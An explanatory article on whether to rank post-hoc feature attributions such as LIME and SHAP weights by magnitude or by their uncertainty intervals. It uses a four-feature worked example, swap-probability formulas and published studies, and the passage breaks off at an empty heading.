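# Ranking feature weights by uncertainty or by magnitude in post-hoc explanations

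## What does a ranking of feature weights show, and what does an interval around a weight measure?

A machine-learning model turns a set of inputs, called features, into a prediction. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts, age and postcode and return a probability of default. If the model is a short linear formula, a reader can see from the formula what each feature adds. Neural networks and ensembles of several hundred decision trees are too complex to read this way, so people usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after the model is trained.

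The most common post-hoc explanations give each feature a number, its feature weight, which expresses the feature's influence on one prediction or on the model as a whole. Software typically draws the weights as a bar chart in magnitude order, sorted by absolute value with the largest at the top. Many methods also put an interval around each weight. The interval width, the upper bound minus the lower bound, presumably affects how much a reader should trust a feature's position in the chart, and some researchers use it to change the order. Whether this makes sense depends on what the weights and intervals measure, and what the intervals measure differs a good deal from method to method.

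### How LIME and SHAP compute a weight

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains one prediction at a time. The procedure starts from the case in question, x, and generates many altered copies of it, or perturbations, for instance by deleting words from a text. It runs the model f on every copy z and gives each copy a proximity score π(z) that falls off with distance from x. Then it fits a linear formula g by choosing the coefficients that minimise

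Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The coefficients of g are the feature weights. g only has to approximate the model near x, however the model behaves elsewhere. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME returns a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Suppose a model uses only income and debt. With neither known, the best guess is the average prediction, say 0.20. Knowing income alone moves the expected prediction to 0.30, knowing debt alone leaves it at 0.20, and knowing both gives the actual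 prediction, 0.50. Income therefore contributes 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after debt, and SHAP takes the average, 0.20. Debt contributes nothing if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its weight is 0.10. The two weights add up to 0.30, exactly the gap between this prediction and the average one. With M features the averaging runs over every possible order of arrival, which gives

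φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over the sets of features that leave out feature i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The number of such sets doubles with every added feature, so for most models exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Kernel SHAP, from the same paper, works with a sample of the sets and recovers the weights by linear regression. It is LIME's regression with a different π, one that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the solution comes out as the Shapley values.

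Both methods depend on choices that the bar chart does not show. SHAP requires a definition of "not known". One option fills the gap with values from a background sample, regardless of the other features; another uses only values that are plausible given the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two options agree only when the features are independent, and they conclude from a survey of the field that no method of this kind is free of assumptions. LIME requires a definition of "nearby". A weight of 0.30 is therefore relative to some reference or neighbourhood, and two methods can rank the same features differently without either containing an arithmetical mistake. The interval around a weight is normally calculated with these choices fixed, so it does not show how much the weight would change under a different reference or neighbourhood.

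The weights described so far are local, meaning that they apply to one prediction. A global weight describes the model as a whole, and the usual way to get one from SHAP is to average a feature's absolute local weights over many cases. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that features that matter globally may not matter in a given case, and vice versa, so local and global rankings can differ.

### Four features with intervals

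An invented example will make the rest easier to follow. Suppose a method returns these local weights for a single prediction:

| Feature | Weight | Interval | Width | Position in the magnitude order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | [0.02, 0.58] | 0.56 | 1 |
| B | 0.22 | [0.18, 0.26] | 0.08 | 2 |
| C | −0.15 | [−0.25, −0.05] | 0.20 | 3 |
| D | 0.020 | [0.016, 0.024] | 0.008 | 4 |

The features rank A, B, C, D by magnitude. C comes third because the ranking uses the absolute value of its negative weight. A comes first although its interval contains all of B's and extends down to 0.02, the point weight of D. The widest interval is seventy times as wide as the narrowest, but interval width does not affect the ranking.

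A reader cannot guess the width of a feature's interval from its weight. In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) reran explanations 100 times on the same cases and correlated each feature's weight with its spread across the runs. The mean correlation was 0.128 on a diabetes dataset and 0.010 on a synthetic one. If it had been strongly negative, the top-ranked features would also have had the weights that varied least across runs, and the intervals would have added little to the ranking.

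### Fidelity, stability and reliability

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches the behaviour of the particular model it explains. Stability is how little the explanation changes when it is recomputed. Reliability is how far a reader can count on the displayed order, and it requires both fidelity and stability. An explanation can easily have one without the other. For example, an alphabetical list of the features is perfectly stable because it is the same on every run, but it explains nothing because it is also the same for every model.

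Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, put this point formally. Their infidelity measure disturbs the input x by a random amount I and compares the change in output that the weights Φ imply with the change that actually occurs:

infidelity = E[ ( I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

Yeh and colleagues measure sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation when x moves within a small radius. This is stability across neighbouring inputs, which is closely related to stability across repeated computations. A constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity, much as an alphabetical list of features never changes order. Yeh and colleagues also show that moderate smoothing, which averages an explanation over nearby inputs, can reduce sensitivity and improve fidelity at the same time. However, *φ-Table* (2025), which reviews this literature,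 notes that smoothing and robust training can make explanations steadier without necessarily keeping them faithful. A ranking that has become more stable therefore still needs a separate check against the model.

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, tested fidelity and stability separately. They trained six models on 5,964 shipments with 47 features to predict whether goods would travel by air or by land and sea. To test fidelity, they set the five features with the largest global SHAP weights to average values. This changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for five random features, and the top five had the larger effect in every model. To test stability, they retrained each model twenty times and compared the sets of top five features, ignoring order. They measured overlap by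 Jaccard similarity, the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.80 for gradient boosting (an ensemble that adds decision trees one after another) and 0.38 for the baseline neural network. Two retrained boosting models usually shared four or five of their top five features, while two retrained networks shared two or three. The network's weights passed the fidelity test each time, even though its top five features changed between retrainings.

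### Where the spread comes from

Each of those twenty runs used a new split of the data, a newly trained model, and a fresh random sample of feature sets inside Kernel SHAP. The Jaccard figures combine the variation from all three sources, and a reader needs to separate them to know what an interval's width means.

Sampling uncertainty is the variation in a weight that arises because the explanation method uses a finite number of random samples, even when the model stays fixed. It affects both LIME and Kernel SHAP. In *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025) added smaller and smaller disturbances to a model's input and expected the variance of the explanations to shrink with them. For these two methods, the variance levelled off at a noise floor caused by the methods' own sampling. More samples reduce this noise, so in principle enough computation can remove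 it.

Some methods have no sampling uncertainty. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values exactly. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which introduced it, reports zero estimation variability. Running TreeSHAP twice on the same model and case gives identical values, so an interval for sampling uncertainty would have width zero.

However, a weight can change a lot when the model is retrained on other data or with another random seed. This variation is called refit uncertainty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of them. The instability arises when features carry much of the same information, as income and the ratio of debt to income do in lending data. One training run builds its first trees on income, which then gets most of the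 credit, while a run with another seed starts with the ratio. The two models predict about equally well but rank the two features in opposite orders.

From this, Caraker and colleagues derive an impossibility theorem. If equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the pair unranked. So when features overlap in this way, no ranking can be at once faithful, stable under retraining and complete (placing every feature above or below every other), even if the weights within each model are computed exactly.

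Refit uncertainty also has to be estimated with some care. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, train the model k times, average the k weights of a feature, and estimate the variance of that average as

(1/k + c) · (sample variance of the k weights)

If every refit uses fresh data, c is zero. With real data the refits have to share cases, which makes their results too similar, so the usual correction sets c to the number of test cases divided by the number of training cases. With 15 refits and an 80/20 split, the correction makes the interval about 2.2 times as wide. Uncorrected intervals generally covered the true value less often than they should. Even the corrected interval describes the average weight over many refits, and the weight from one new refit can easily fall outside it. When Golchian and Wright filled gaps in the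 data once and treated the filled values as real, the intervals were too narrow. In most settings, only repeated imputation, which fills the gaps many times with different plausible values, brought coverage near the intended 95%.

Refitting repeats one training procedure. Other procedures may do just as well on the same data (the Rashomon effect), and they may rely on other features. In the freight study, the six models differed by less than four percentage points in accuracy, yet the Jaccard similarity between two models' top-5 sets averaged only 0.44, and was 0.11 for one pair. Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's weights over the twenty runs before comparing the models, so noise from sampling and refitting can explain little of this disagreement. An interval for one model's weights does not measure disagreement between models. As *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025)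 notes, LIME and SHAP estimate a feature's importance only for the model being explained.

An interval around a feature weight can also reflect uncertainty in the model's own prediction. A leaf of a decision tree predicts the share of its training cases that belong to the target class, and this share is less reliable when the leaf has few cases. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, keep the structure of the tree fixed and consider adding m cases of unknown class to a leaf that holds N cases, n of them in the target class. The leaf's prediction could then lie between n/(N + m) and (n + m)/(N + m). For a leaf with 20 of 60 cases in the class, one extra case gives a range from 0.328 to 0.344. For a leaf with 2 of 6, which makes the same prediction, the range is 0.286 to 0.429. Every SHAP value of a tree is a weighted sum of its leaf values, so the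 ranges carry over to the feature weights. Their width depends on how many extra cases the user chooses to allow for, and they have no probability attached. The method Calibrated Explanations also starts from uncertainty in the prediction, which it expresses as an interval around a calibrated probability.

Global weights also depend on which cases go into the average. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) presents a method for computing rank intervals, which are ranges of positions that contain a feature's true rank with a stated probability. The paper treats the choice of cases as one of several sources of variance and states that the method can quantify only one source at a time.

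The width of 0.56 around feature A can't be interpreted without knowing its source. If it is sampling uncertainty, an afternoon of running more perturbations might shrink it to almost nothing, and A would then settle somewhere between 0.02 and 0.58, quite possibly below B. If it is refit uncertainty, more perturbations won't narrow it. If it comes from a thinly populated leaf, the model has seen few cases like this one, which is a reason to doubt the prediction as well as the explanation.

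### Credible intervals from BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

The best-known intervals for LIME and Kernel SHAP cover sampling uncertainty. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, replaced the ordinary regression inside the two methods with a Bayesian one and named the results BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. Bayesian regression begins with a probability distribution over the possible coefficients, the prior, and updates it with data to obtain the posterior. The data here are the perturbations and the model's outputs for them. Slack and colleagues assume that each output is a linear function of the perturbed features plus an error:

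f(z) = φ·z + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

The variance of the error is small for perturbations close to the case and large for distant ones, so the near ones count for more, as in LIME. With a normal prior on φ and a standard prior on σ², the posterior has a closed form. Given σ²,

φ ~ N(φ̂, σ²V), with V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹ and φ̂ = VZᵀΠY

where the rows of Z are the perturbations, Π is a diagonal matrix that holds their proximity scores, I is the identity matrix and Y lists the model's outputs. The algorithm draws many values of φ from the posterior, and the range that holds the middle 95% of the draws for a feature is its 95% credible interval.

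The centre φ̂ is the weight that LIME or Kernel SHAP would have returned with the same proximity function. BayesLIME therefore keeps the same order by magnitude and adds an interval around each weight. In an example from COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants in the United States, the intervals from 100 perturbations overlapped too much to tell which feature ranked first. With 2,000 perturbations, the intervals were narrower, and one feature, the defendant being female, clearly ranked first.

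Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by computing them from 100 perturbations and counting how often they contained the weight computed from 10,000. Across the datasets and image classes, the BayesLIME intervals contained it 91.4% to 97.2% of the time and the BayesSHAP intervals 87.9% to 98.4%, which is respectable for a nominal 95%. The test treats as true the weight that the same method would return for the same model with more samples, so it doesn't show whether the intervals would contain the weight from a retrained model or a different one.

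Two properties of these intervals matter when sorting features by width. First, the widths shrink toward zero as perturbations are added, roughly with the square root of their number, so halving a width takes about four times as many. Adding perturbations does not remove the misfit between the linear formula and the model, which Slack and colleagues track separately as error uncertainty. A very narrow interval can therefore surround the coefficient of a line that fits badly, in which case the explanation is stable but not faithful to the model. Second, in their derivation of how many perturbations a user needs, the variance is similar for all features if these are coded simply as present or absent. Widths as uneven as those of A and D would then be unusual, and the differences between widths would carry little information about the features.

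### Intervals for the best model in the population

Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, estimate a different quantity. They distinguish an auditor, who wants to know how a particular trained model works, from a scientist, who wants to know how the world works and uses the model as a stand-in. The scientist needs an explanation of the best possible model, the one that would minimise expected error over the whole distribution of data. Nobody has that model, so they construct intervals that should contain its feature weights with, say, 95% probability.

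The interval around a weight can be constructed in three ways. The frequentist method considers every model whose training error is within a set amount of the lowest, and reports the smallest and largest weights that any of them gives the feature. The Bayesian method draws models from a posterior distribution, explains each one and takes quantiles of the feature's weight. The conformal method is for models whose posterior takes too much computation to sample. It draws models from the prior and treats each as the true model. For each, it generates artificial labels, trains a new model on them and records how far the new model's explanation is from the true model's. A high quantile of these distances becomes the margin around the actual explanation.

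They tested all three on synthetic data with three features, two of them almost perfectly correlated, and added a naive method that simply refits the model many times and reports the spread of the weights. Every interval was supposed to reach 95% coverage:

| Method | Coverage of the true weight | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive refits | 51% | 0.25 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |
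| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |

The naive intervals were the narrowest by far and missed the true value about half the time. An illustration in the same paper suggests why. When only one of two near-identical features drives the outcome, the refitted models consistently understate its importance, so they agree on a wrong value. Ranking features higher for having narrow intervals would, on these data, favor the method that was wrong most often. The other methods cover the true value more often, but their intervals are wider and depend on assumptions. When Marx and colleagues gave the Bayesian method a prior with the wrong mean, its coverage fell to 75%.

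The same interval can therefore suit one reader and mislead another. Suppose BayesSHAP gives feature A the interval [0.02, 0.58]. A lender who has to explain why a deployed model refused an applicant can use this interval as it is, because it concerns the model that made the decision. An economist who wants to know whether A drives defaults in general would need the kind of interval Marx and colleagues construct, which would probably be wider because BayesSHAP takes the one trained model as given.

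## How often does the order by magnitude change?

Two features swap places in the magnitude order when the errors in their weights exceed the gap between them. The width of a feature's interval therefore matters relative to the distance to neighbouring weights, and even a feature with a narrow interval can lose its position if a neighbour is very close. Under a few assumptions, the gap and the two intervals determine the chance of a swap. Several studies have counted swaps directly and found them in anywhere from almost none to about half of all runs, depending on what changes between runs.

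### The chance that two features swap places

Take two features i and j whose true weights have magnitudes wᵢ and wⱼ, with i ahead by Δ = wᵢ − wⱼ. One run of the explanation method returns wᵢ + eᵢ and wⱼ + eⱼ. Suppose the errors are jointly normal with mean zero, standard deviations σᵢ and σⱼ, and correlation ρ. Feature j overtakes i whenever eⱼ − eᵢ exceeds Δ. That difference is itself normal with mean zero, and its standard deviation is

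s = √(σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2ρσᵢσⱼ)

so the chance of a swap is

P(swap) = Φ(−Δ / s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Two features with equal weights swap half the time. A gap as large as s brings the chance down to 16%, and a gap of twice s to 2.3%.

For features A and B of the running example, the gap is 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08. If the intervals are at the 95% level, each spans 3.92 standard deviations, which gives σ = 0.56/3.92 = 0.143 for A and 0.08/3.92 = 0.020 for B. With independent errors, s is 0.144, the ratio Δ/s is 0.55, and the chance of a swap is about 29%. The same calculation gives 16% for A and C and 10% for B and C. Two runs of the method will put A and B in different orders 41% of the time (2 × 0.29 × 0.71), because the swap can happen in either run.

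Correlation between the errors barely matters for A and B, because nearly all the spread comes from A. A correlation of 0.9 lowers the chance that they swap to 26%, and one of −0.9 raises it to 31%. Correlation matters a lot when both weights are about equally uncertain. If two features have the same gap of 0.08 but each has a standard deviation of 0.10, they swap 29% of the time with independent errors, 4% with a correlation of 0.9, and 34% with a correlation of −0.9.

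Negative correlation is quite common with SHAP. The weights for one prediction have a fixed total, so an error that raises one weight must lower others. Caraker and colleagues show that when m features share a fixed total and vary equally, the correlation between any two is −1/(m − 1). The variance of their difference is then m/(m − 1) times what it would be under independence, which is double for a pair. They also point out that the constraint does not apply across retrained models, since a different model makes a different prediction and the total changes. A chart that draws each interval separately does not show ρ. Anyone who has the underlying draws or refits can count how often the order changes instead of using the formula.

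The formula treats the point weights as true, whereas a real gap is an estimate. It also assumes normal errors, and it goes wrong for a weight whose errors often carry it across zero, because the magnitude then starts to grow again. Caraker and colleagues compared its predictions with actual swaps among 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets, counting how often retrained models put a pair in its less common order:

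| Δ / s | Pairs | Predicted swaps | Observed swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 674 | 40.1% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 22.7% | 22.9% |
| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 12.7% | 15.1% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| above 3 | 113 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The predicted and observed swaps match closely except for near-ties, where the formula predicts more than twice as many swaps as occurred. One plausible reason is that trees ignore some features, and two weights of exactly zero never swap. Some of the agreement is expected because the gap, the spread and the swaps all come from the same set of models. The normal assumption worked well for boosted trees on one dataset, but it fails for the lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and set the others to zero. The weight of a feature in such a group is either large or zero, so a normal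 distribution describes it poorly.

### Swaps that more sampling removes

If the spread of A and B is sampling uncertainty, four times as many samples would roughly halve s and cut the chance of a swap between A and B from 29% to 13%. Sixteen times as many would cut it to about 1%. For an exact tie, the chance stays at one half however many samples are added, because Φ(0) is one half for any s. Near-ties need many samples, since the number required grows with 1/Δ².

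A control run by Caraker and colleagues indicates how much instability is of this removable sort in the Wisconsin breast cancer data, whose 30 features form 435 pairs. They called a pair unstable if its flip rate, the frequency of order reversals between runs, was above 10%. They trained one neural network and ran Kernel SHAP on it 20 times, each time filling in unknown features from a different background sample of 50 cases. This made 47 pairs (11%) unstable. With background samples of 200 cases, the number fell to 18 (4%). When they trained 20 networks from different random starting points, 380 pairs (87%) were unstable. The features "worst perimeter" and "worst area", which measure nearly the same property of a cell nucleus, never swapped when the network stayed fixed but had a flip rate of 40% across the retrained networks.

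So most of the instability in this experiment came from the model. The 11% probably understates the noise in a chart for a single case, because the experiment ranked global weights, which average out noise over many cases. Still, if a network's ranking stabilizes after a longer Kernel SHAP run, that is very little evidence that the ranking would stay the same after retraining.

### Swaps after retraining

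Boosted trees give a cleaner measurement because TreeSHAP adds no sampling noise. On the same cancer data, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models with XGBoost, a gradient-boosting library, and found 162 unstable pairs (37%). Each model had its own split into training and test cases, which somewhat exaggerates the effect of retraining. When they kept the split fixed and changed only the random seed, 102 pairs (23%) were still unstable.

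A seed only matters if training uses randomness. XGBoost is deterministic when it trains on all rows and columns, so 50 seeds produced 50 identical rankings. But when the seed stayed fixed and each model was trained on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs became unstable. A bank that never changes its seed will get the same chart until it updates its data.

Resampling inside the explanation step does not reduce this kind of variation. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 between features, the flip rate within correlated groups was 18.7% for a single model and 18.8% after recomputing SHAP on bootstrap samples of the cases. Averaging the weights of 25 separately trained models reduced it to 3.7%.

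In the finding that 68% of 77 public datasets have unstable rankings, a dataset counted as unstable if a single correlated pair had a flip rate above 10%. Datasets with more pairs meet this criterion more easily, and the share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. The finding does not mean that the top feature changes in 68% of cases. A simulated lending example from the same authors is more informative about how often that happens. They generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, trained 25 models, and looked up the top reason for refusal for each of 6,602 refused applicants. For 43.2% of them, the top reason depended on which model was used. This is a large effect, but the simulation was set up with correlated features, which are the sort that produce it.

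Retraining also tends to change feature weights more for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues trained ensembles of boosted trees and of neural networks on three datasets, varying the starting state and the subset of training data. They measured the variance of each local weight across an ensemble, and classed an input as unfamiliar when the models disagreed unusually strongly about its prediction. On the Adult census data, the variance for unfamiliar inputs was about 5.5 times as high as for familiar ones with exact Shapley values and TreeSHAP, and about 4.3 times as high with Kernel SHAP. With SmoothGrad, which averages a neural network's gradients over noisy copies of the input, the variance was higher for unfamiliar inputs on the other two datasets but not on Adult.

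Shaikhina and colleagues measured variances rather than changes of rank, but the swap formula gives a rough idea of the effect on rank. If the variance grows fivefold and the gap stays the same, s grows by a factor of 2.2, and a pair that used to swap 2.3% of the time swaps about 19% of the time. This is only rough because the gap may well be different for an unfamiliar input. Part of the increase in variance is arithmetic, because when models disagree strongly about a prediction, their Shapley values have different totals, so at least some of the weights must differ too. With exact Shapley values, the variance rose about threefold for marital status, sixfold for age and elevenfold for race, so a reader can't apply one correction factor to the whole chart.

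### Swaps between accurate models of different kinds

A developer may find a boosted ensemble and a logistic regression about equally good and choose either. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, examined how this choice affects the ranking. The study covered 24 datasets and five types of model: three boosted ensembles (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), random forests, and logistic regression. It used only the test cases on which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of the total. It compared the SHAP weights of every pair of models by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

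Over 93,510 comparisons, the average agreement between rankings was 0.68 for two tree-based models and 0.42 for a tree-based model and logistic regression. Agreement was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the top three features differed, though only 8.0% of pairs had no top-three feature in common. On the Adult data, two models produced lists that a fairness auditor would respond to quite differently: for the same people and the same predictions, XGBoost relied mostly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age.

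Linear models and trees can weight features differently because trees can learn interactions. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP weight is its coefficient times its value's distance from the average, whatever the other features are. A tree can learn that experience counts for more in people with more education, and the weight of experience then depends on education too. If the real relationship contains interactions like this one, more data will not make the two kinds of model agree. Thackshanaramana presents this as a theorem and concludes that the class of model is the main cause of disagreement.

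That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. In the study's cleanest experiment, which fixed the data split, XGBoost models with different seeds agreed perfectly, while agreement between XGBoost and logistic regression was 0.37. But the seed has no effect on XGBoost without subsampling, so the XGBoost models may simply have been identical. The neural network results also fit the conclusion poorly, since two networks agreed at 0.55, hardly more than the 0.51 between a network and a tree-based model. The explanation method may also contribute, because the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression. When it used LIME for all models on five datasets, the difference between same-class and cross-class agreement shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana plausibly attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, but how much of the larger difference is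 specific to SHAP remains unclear.

For individual cases, the study proposes a reliability score. Take k models that make the same prediction for a case x, and average the Spearman correlation of their weights over all pairs:

R(x) = [2 / (k(k − 1))] · Σ ρ(φₐ(x), φ_b(x))

where the sum runs over all pairs of models a and b, and φₐ(x) is the list of weights that model a gives the features. To test the score, Thackshanaramana computed it from four models and checked the explanation against the fifth. When R was above 0.7, the fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time. When R was below 0.5, it agreed 34.1% of the time, which the study describes as barely above chance.

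The score evidently separates stable cases from unstable ones, and it requires no new training if a team has kept its candidate models. The two thresholds come from the same datasets as the test, so the figures may be lower elsewhere. Four of the five models were tree-based, so a high score partly reflects agreement among similar models. The published code correlates signed weights, which compares orders from most positive to most negative rather than orders by magnitude. Because a Spearman correlation covers the whole list, many lower-ranked features in a stable order can produce a high score even when the top two keep changing places.

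### The impossibility theorem for correlated features

When retraining changes the order of features, it mostly swaps those that carry the same information. The impossibility theorem of Caraker and colleagues covers this case, using strict definitions of faithful, stable and complete rankings. A ranking is faithful to a model only if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the larger weight. It is stable only if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce, and complete only if it has no ties.

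The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model gives j the larger weight and another gives k the larger weight. A complete ranking must place one of the two higher, and a stable ranking keeps that order for every model. At least one model gives the lower-ranked feature the larger weight, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof.

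The argument is very short because the assumption already contains most of the conflict. Stability is also a strict requirement here, since a single model among thousands that orders the features differently is enough to violate it. The theorem alone doesn't establish how often this happens. In practice, the important questions are when the Rashomon property holds and how often the order reverses.

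Caraker and colleagues derive the property from symmetry. If exchanging two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and the training procedure treats their columns alike, then each order is equally likely. They state one version of this result for any positive correlation, but they assume in the proof that the two orders are equally likely. This requires the features to be interchangeable in the data as well as correlated, and real features rarely are. For unequal features the swap formula applies again, and it makes the two orders equally likely only when Δ is zero.

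In the paper's own data, correlated features changed order more often when their importance was nearly equal. In the cancer data, worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, and their flip rate was 48%. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their flip rate was 2%. In loan data from Lending Club, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, yet no correlated pair was unstable, because age mattered about three times as much. It is less certain how large the difference in importance has to be. For features with a correlation of 0.9 and true effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the flip rate was 48% in one of the paper's simulations and zero in another.

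The ways out each give up one requirement or change the problem. One can keep the ranking of a single model, which is faithful and complete, and accept that retraining may reverse it. Or one can train M models, average their weights, and report features as tied when the averages are too close to separate. Caraker and colleagues call this DASH and recommend it. Averaging divides s by √M, so to bring the chance of a swap down to 5% takes

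M ≥ 2.71 · s² / Δ²

models. If the intervals of A and B showed refit uncertainty, nine models would be enough. For worst perimeter and worst area the formula gives about 120. With 25 models the observed flip rate of that pair was still 29.8%. It dropped to zero with 50, but the study had only 50 models in total, so there was probably nothing left to vary.

Averaging weights across models makes an explanation less faithful to any single model. Shaikhina and colleagues proved that the average of several models' Shapley values is exactly the Shapley value of the averaged model. Averaged local weights therefore correctly explain an ensemble that nobody has deployed, and they may understate the reason one particular model refused an applicant. For questions about a specific deployed model, Caraker and colleagues themselves suggest showing that model's own weights next to the average, with a warning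 that its weights are unstable.

Other remedies change the model or the question. Removing redundant features before training eliminates the conflict, but it changes the predictions and may lose useful information. Conditional SHAP, which fills in unknown features with values that fit the known ones, does not help in general, because the theorem still applies when two features have equal effects and the same role in the causal structure. A simulation supported this, although it used a software option that only approximates conditional SHAP. Caraker and colleagues argue that every method must either keep a single model's unstable order or accept ties. Their proof covers only methods that return one definite ranking, not those that return probabilities, intervals or sets, so it does not rule out a ranking reported with its uncertainty.

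### What happens to near-duplicate features

A different response is to define importance so that duplicates no longer compete for the same credit. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, propose a global weight of this kind. For each feature i, their method selects a small neighbourhood of features that depend strongly on it. It then estimates U, the information feature i provides about the model's output once the neighbours are known, and J, the information that the feature and its neighbours provide together. The weight is

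MCIR = 2U / (U + J)

which lies between 0 and 1. A feature that adds nothing to its neighbours has a U of zero and therefore a weight of zero.

To test this, Sengupta and colleagues added duplicates and near-duplicates to synthetic data. MCIR gave these features lower weights when their neighbours already contained the information, and it had its clearest advantage over SHAP and the other alternatives in this setting. On real data the comparison was mixed. They also prove a bound on how much estimation error can change the order. If every information estimate is within δ of its true value, and U + J is at least c for every feature, with δ no more than a quarter of c, then each weight is off by at most 8δ/c. Only features whose true weights lie within 16δ/c of each other can swap. The swap formula also implies that features with close weights are the ones at risk of swapping, but it assumes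 normally distributed errors instead of a hard limit on their size.

The bound holds the model fixed, so it covers errors that better estimation can reduce but not refit uncertainty. The definition also makes each of two exact copies redundant given the other. If income appears twice in the data and each copy is in the other's neighbourhood, both receive a weight of zero. The copies no longer swap ranks at the top of the chart, but a reader could conclude that income does not matter to the model, even if it matters more than any other feature.

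## Which sorting rules use uncertainty, and what is each one good for?

If noise can decide which of two features comes first, using the intervals might give a better order than using the point weights alone. Few people rank features this way. *RoSHAP* (2026), which proposes a ranking score based on the whole distribution of a feature's SHAP values across resamples, notes that people who select features with SHAP typically rank them by mean absolute value. Alternatives are easy to write down, but the six rules below produce five different orders on the four features of the running example, and none matches the order by magnitude.

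### Six rules applied to the example

In this section, m is the magnitude |w| of a feature's weight, h is half the interval width, and s = h/1.96 is the standard error implied by a 95% interval. Each rule computes a score from these numbers and sorts features by it, largest first unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Rule | Score | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | m | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.020 | A, B, C, D |
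| Widest first | 2h | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.008 | A, C, B, D |
| Narrowest first | 2h, smallest first | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.008 | D, B, C, A |
| Lower bound | m − h | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.016 | B, C, A, D |
| Ratio | m / h | 1.07 | 5.50 | 1.50 | 5.00 | B, D, C, A |
| Squared weight over half-width | m² / h | 0.32 | 1.21 | 0.23 | 0.10 | B, A, C, D |
| Shrunken weight | m · τ² / (τ² + s²), τ = 0.15 | 0.157 | 0.216 | 0.134 | 0.020 | B, A, C, D |

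The lower bound is the smallest magnitude that the interval allows. If an interval includes zero, the bound is zero, and all such features tie for last place. The ratio counts the half-widths between the weight and zero, so it is above 1 whenever the interval excludes zero. The squared rule multiplies the magnitude by the ratio. It is a compromise between the two, and none of the loss functions discussed below leads to it. (The ensured ranking in Calibrated Explanations combines weight and width by yet another formula.)

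A shrunken weight is the estimated weight multiplied by τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ is the standard deviation of the model's true feature weights around zero and s is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. If the true weights and the errors are both normally distributed, this is the best guess at the true weight. *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (Henderson and Hartman, 2025) applies the same factor to units such as schools and hospitals. With τ = 0.15, the factor is 0.98 for B, whose error is small, and 0.52 for A, whose error is nearly as large as τ. A's weight drops from 0.30 to 0.157, and B moves ahead of it.

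The order depends on τ. If τ is above 0.234, A keeps first place and the order matches the order by magnitude. If τ is below 0.123, C passes A as well, and the order matches the order by lower bound. A user can estimate τ from the weights by subtracting the average s² from the average w². Here that gives τ = 0.19 and the same order as τ = 0.15, but four weights are far too few for a precise estimate.

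### Why width alone is not a measure of importance

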